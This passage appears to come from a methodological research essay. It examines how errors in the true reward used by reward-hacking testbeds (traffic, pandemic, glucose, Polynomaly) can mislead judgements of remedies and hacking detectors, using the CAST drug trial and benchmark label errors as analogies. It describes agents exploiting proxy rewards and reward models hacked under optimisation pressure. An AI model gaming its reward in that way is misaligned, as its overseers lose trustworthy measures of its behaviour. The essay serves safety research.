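In the traffic task, G's error in the comparison would have to exceed 55,100 points for the finding of damage to be wrong, but an error of just over 100 would reverse the order of the two best remedies. In the pandemic task, the gap between the two best remedies is smaller than the best remedy's spread across seeds, so their order would be doubtful even if G were perfect. In the gridworld, by contrast, the best remedy gains almost as much as unrestrained training loses.

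Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward, G, to choose the strength of each penalty, and they report the best setting. They did this for every version, so the comparison is fair in that sense. But G is normally protected by the fact that nobody optimises for it, and using G to choose a setting weakens that protection.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks again, and its remedy depends on G even more directly. The method corrects a flawed proxy by learning from preferences between pairs of runs. Collecting enough expert judgements would be too expensive, so the researchers simulate them by sampling preferences from the ground-truth reward, then score the corrected agent on the same reward. This is a good test of whether the method can recover a reward from noisy comparisons, and in most of the environments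 it needed fewer comparisons than competing methods. But if the ground truth is wrong about patients, the method would learn the same mistake, so the experiment can't show whether it would help a patient in that case.

### Whether warnings are sturdier

These differences in size suggest that, in general, warnings from testbeds deserve more trust than remedies. There is also a logical reason for this, since one good example is enough to support a warning that something can go wrong. Recommending a remedy means claiming that it will work in cases nobody has tested, and it could fail because of a single omission from G.

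Medicine has a well-known precedent. Patients who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Researchers first gave each patient the drugs. If the irregular beats were suppressed, they randomly assigned the patient to treatment or placebo, so the treatment had already worked by the measure doctors had been using. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

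Doctors could use the irregular beats to tell which patients were in danger, but suppressing the beats with these drugs made the danger worse. Similarly, a true reward could be good evidence that an agent has gone wrong but poor evidence that somebody has fixed it.

Errors in a gold standard can also favour one method over another. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the test labels in ten widely used datasets were wrong. In the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the figure was at least 6%. They then corrected labels and compared models again. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images goes up by 6%. On CIFAR-10, another image collection, a 5% increase is enough for VGG-11 to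 overtake the larger VGG-19. The larger networks had reproduced more of the systematic mistakes in the labels, which raised their scores on the original test sets.

This is a milder precedent than CAST, because the larger networks stay ahead at the datasets' actual error rates and fall behind only if those rates increase. But someone picking a method for a noisier setting could easily pick the wrong one.

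There is also good reason to doubt the thesis, because a fall in G can be a false alarm. Two of the five harmful proxies in the original experiments rest on debatable choices about the price of insulin and the politics of lockdowns. Faulty benchmarks produce another kind of false alarm by making competent models look incompetent. Acting on a false alarm can do harm. For example, patients would be worse off if a hospital abandoned a safer insulin policy because it scored badly on expense.

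Some remedies also have support that doesn't come from their scores. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem about staying close to the base policy applies to any reward that correlates with the proxy under ordinary behaviour. If W does, the theorem covers W, including the parts that G omits. Its guarantee may be weak or even empty in practice, but it doesn't depend on G being written correctly. The drugs in CAST had no comparable support, only a plausible hypothesis about what irregular heartbeats do.

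So the thesis holds for warnings that something can happen, and for harms as large as most of those in the table's first column. But it gives no reason to trust a small fall in G more than an equally small gain. A reassuring result, such as a proxy that seems harmless, belongs with the remedies, because it also fails if G leaves something out.

Doctors discovered their mistake because they could count deaths. Death isn't all that matters to a patient, but almost everyone agrees that it matters a great deal, and a drug can change the count only by changing what happens to patients. A testbed has no such measure built in. The nearest equivalent is an outcome so bad that any reasonable version of W would include it, such as a driver never getting home or a glucose level that nobody could survive. Experimenters can record such outcomes separately instead of adding them to a weighted sum. They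 could then detect a remedy that kills patients, though not one that makes them slightly worse off, and only if the simulator models the outcome.

### A detector and its doubtful labels

Detecting reward hacking is also a remedy, and here we can work out exactly how errors in G affect the result. Pan and colleagues built a detection task called Polynomaly, which gives the detector a trusted policy to compare others with. One author labeled the policies based on the true reward. By the paper's counts, the task has 74 policies in five groups, and 38 of them are problematic.

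Suppose half of a set of 400 policies are really bad. A detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the bad policies, and 90% specificity, meaning that it passes 90% of the good ones. The labels have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the detector and the labels make their errors independently, the result is as follows (all these figures are invented):

| Real quality | Label | Policies | Detector flags | Detector passes |
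|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | problematic | 160 | 144 | 16 |
| bad | acceptable | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| good | problematic | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| good | acceptable | 190 | 19 | 171 |

The experimenters can check the detector only against the labels. Of the 170 policies labelled problematic, the detector flags 145, so its sensitivity appears to be 85%. Of the 230 labelled acceptable, it passes 175, so its specificity appears to be 76%. Most of the apparent false alarms are bad policies mislabelled as acceptable. Even a perfect detector would appear to have only 94% sensitivity and 83% specificity.

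The distortion also depends on how common bad policies are. If only a tenth of the policies were bad, the same detector and the same labels would give an apparent sensitivity of 61%, because more than a third of the "problematic" labels would belong to good policies.

Although independent errors make a good detector look worse, a poor detector can look excellent if it shares the labels' errors. Suppose a second detector misses exactly the 40 bad policies that the labels miss, and flags the 10 good policies that the labels wrongly mark as problematic, plus 10 other good ones. Its real sensitivity is 80% and its real specificity 90%, so it is worse than the first detector. But it flags all 170 policies labelled problematic and passes 220 of the 230 labelled acceptable, so its apparent sensitivity is 100% and its apparent specificity 96%. Both figures are higher than those of the first detector,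 and higher than a perfect detector would get against the same labels.

Polynomaly's detectors could share errors with the labels through the trusted policy. They measure how far a policy's choices of action differ from the trusted policy's, and they don't use the true reward. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network with a reasonable true reward. If it does something harmful that G omits, other policies that do the same will look normal to the detector and also be labeled "acceptable".

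Dropping the ambiguous policies probably makes the remaining labels more reliable, since a small error in G is most likely to change the label of a borderline case. But it also removes the cases that are hardest for a detector to classify, so the scores may overstate the performance of any detector that has to handle borderline policies in use.

The groups are small enough for a few labels to matter a lot. Pan and colleagues report the chance that a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The pandemic group has six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs. Their best detector ranked 37 of these correctly, or 88.1%. If somebody relabelled just the problematic policy that the detector scored highest as acceptable, that figure would drop to 75%. If somebody decided that early restrictions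 were right and reversed all 13 labels, it would drop to 11.9%.

Each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one group. Pan and colleagues present them as baselines for others to improve on, and also suggest adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour. If researchers had chosen that detector because it matched labels from G, training would push agents towards whatever the detector misses, including harm that G omits.

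### What an experimenter can do

Experimenters can have several people independently write gold standards for the same task before anyone sees a result, then report every score. For the pandemic simulator, this might mean asking an epidemiologist, an economist and a local official to set the weights. If one policy scores worse under all three sets of weights, the choice of weights no longer matters much. If the results differ, as they do for the two Wordle measures, readers learn that the verdict depends on a value judgement. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tests claims of suddenness in a similar way, by looking for breaks in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

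But independent authors can leave out the same thing. If the simulator has no pedestrians, for example, none of their gold standards can account for them. When the gold standards disagree, someone still has to decide which to believe or leave the question open.

Experimenters can also train an agent directly on G and look at what it does, although a clean result doesn't prove that G is sound. When Laidlaw and colleagues did this, they left out the reward model in their language task because they had found that it "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure". This is useful to know about a gold standard, and more papers could report it. The reward model may still be suitable for scoring agents that never trained on it, since those agents may never exploit the loophole.

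People can judge the final policies, ideally without knowing which method produced them. This comes closest to measuring W itself. It works well when the failure is visible, such as a car parked on a ramp. A glucose run is harder to judge because it lasts 20 days, or 5,760 five-minute steps. A doctor reviewing it will want a summary, such as the hours spent outside the healthy range, and somebody has to choose what the summary includes. Judges also disagree, get tired and can be fooled by behaviour that only looks good, so a panel is better at confirming a large difference than at ranking two similar remedies.

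The easiest precaution is to claim no more than the evidence supports, and replacing the rewards' names with letters is a quick way to check this. A paper that does make a claim about commutes or patients could also state how wrong the reward would have to be for the claim to fail, which takes one line of arithmetic if the paper includes the scores.

However, careful wording adds no evidence, and it tends to get lost when later papers cite the work. Laidlaw and colleagues, who made health the true glucose reward, say that Pan and colleagues had studied the task as an example of reward hacking, but Pan and colleagues had scored it on cost. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also uses health, and describes all its environments and configurations except the gridworld as the same as those in both earlier papers. Someone who read only the latest of the three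 could easily conclude that the agent in the first experiment had sacrificed a patient's health to save money, when it had done the opposite.
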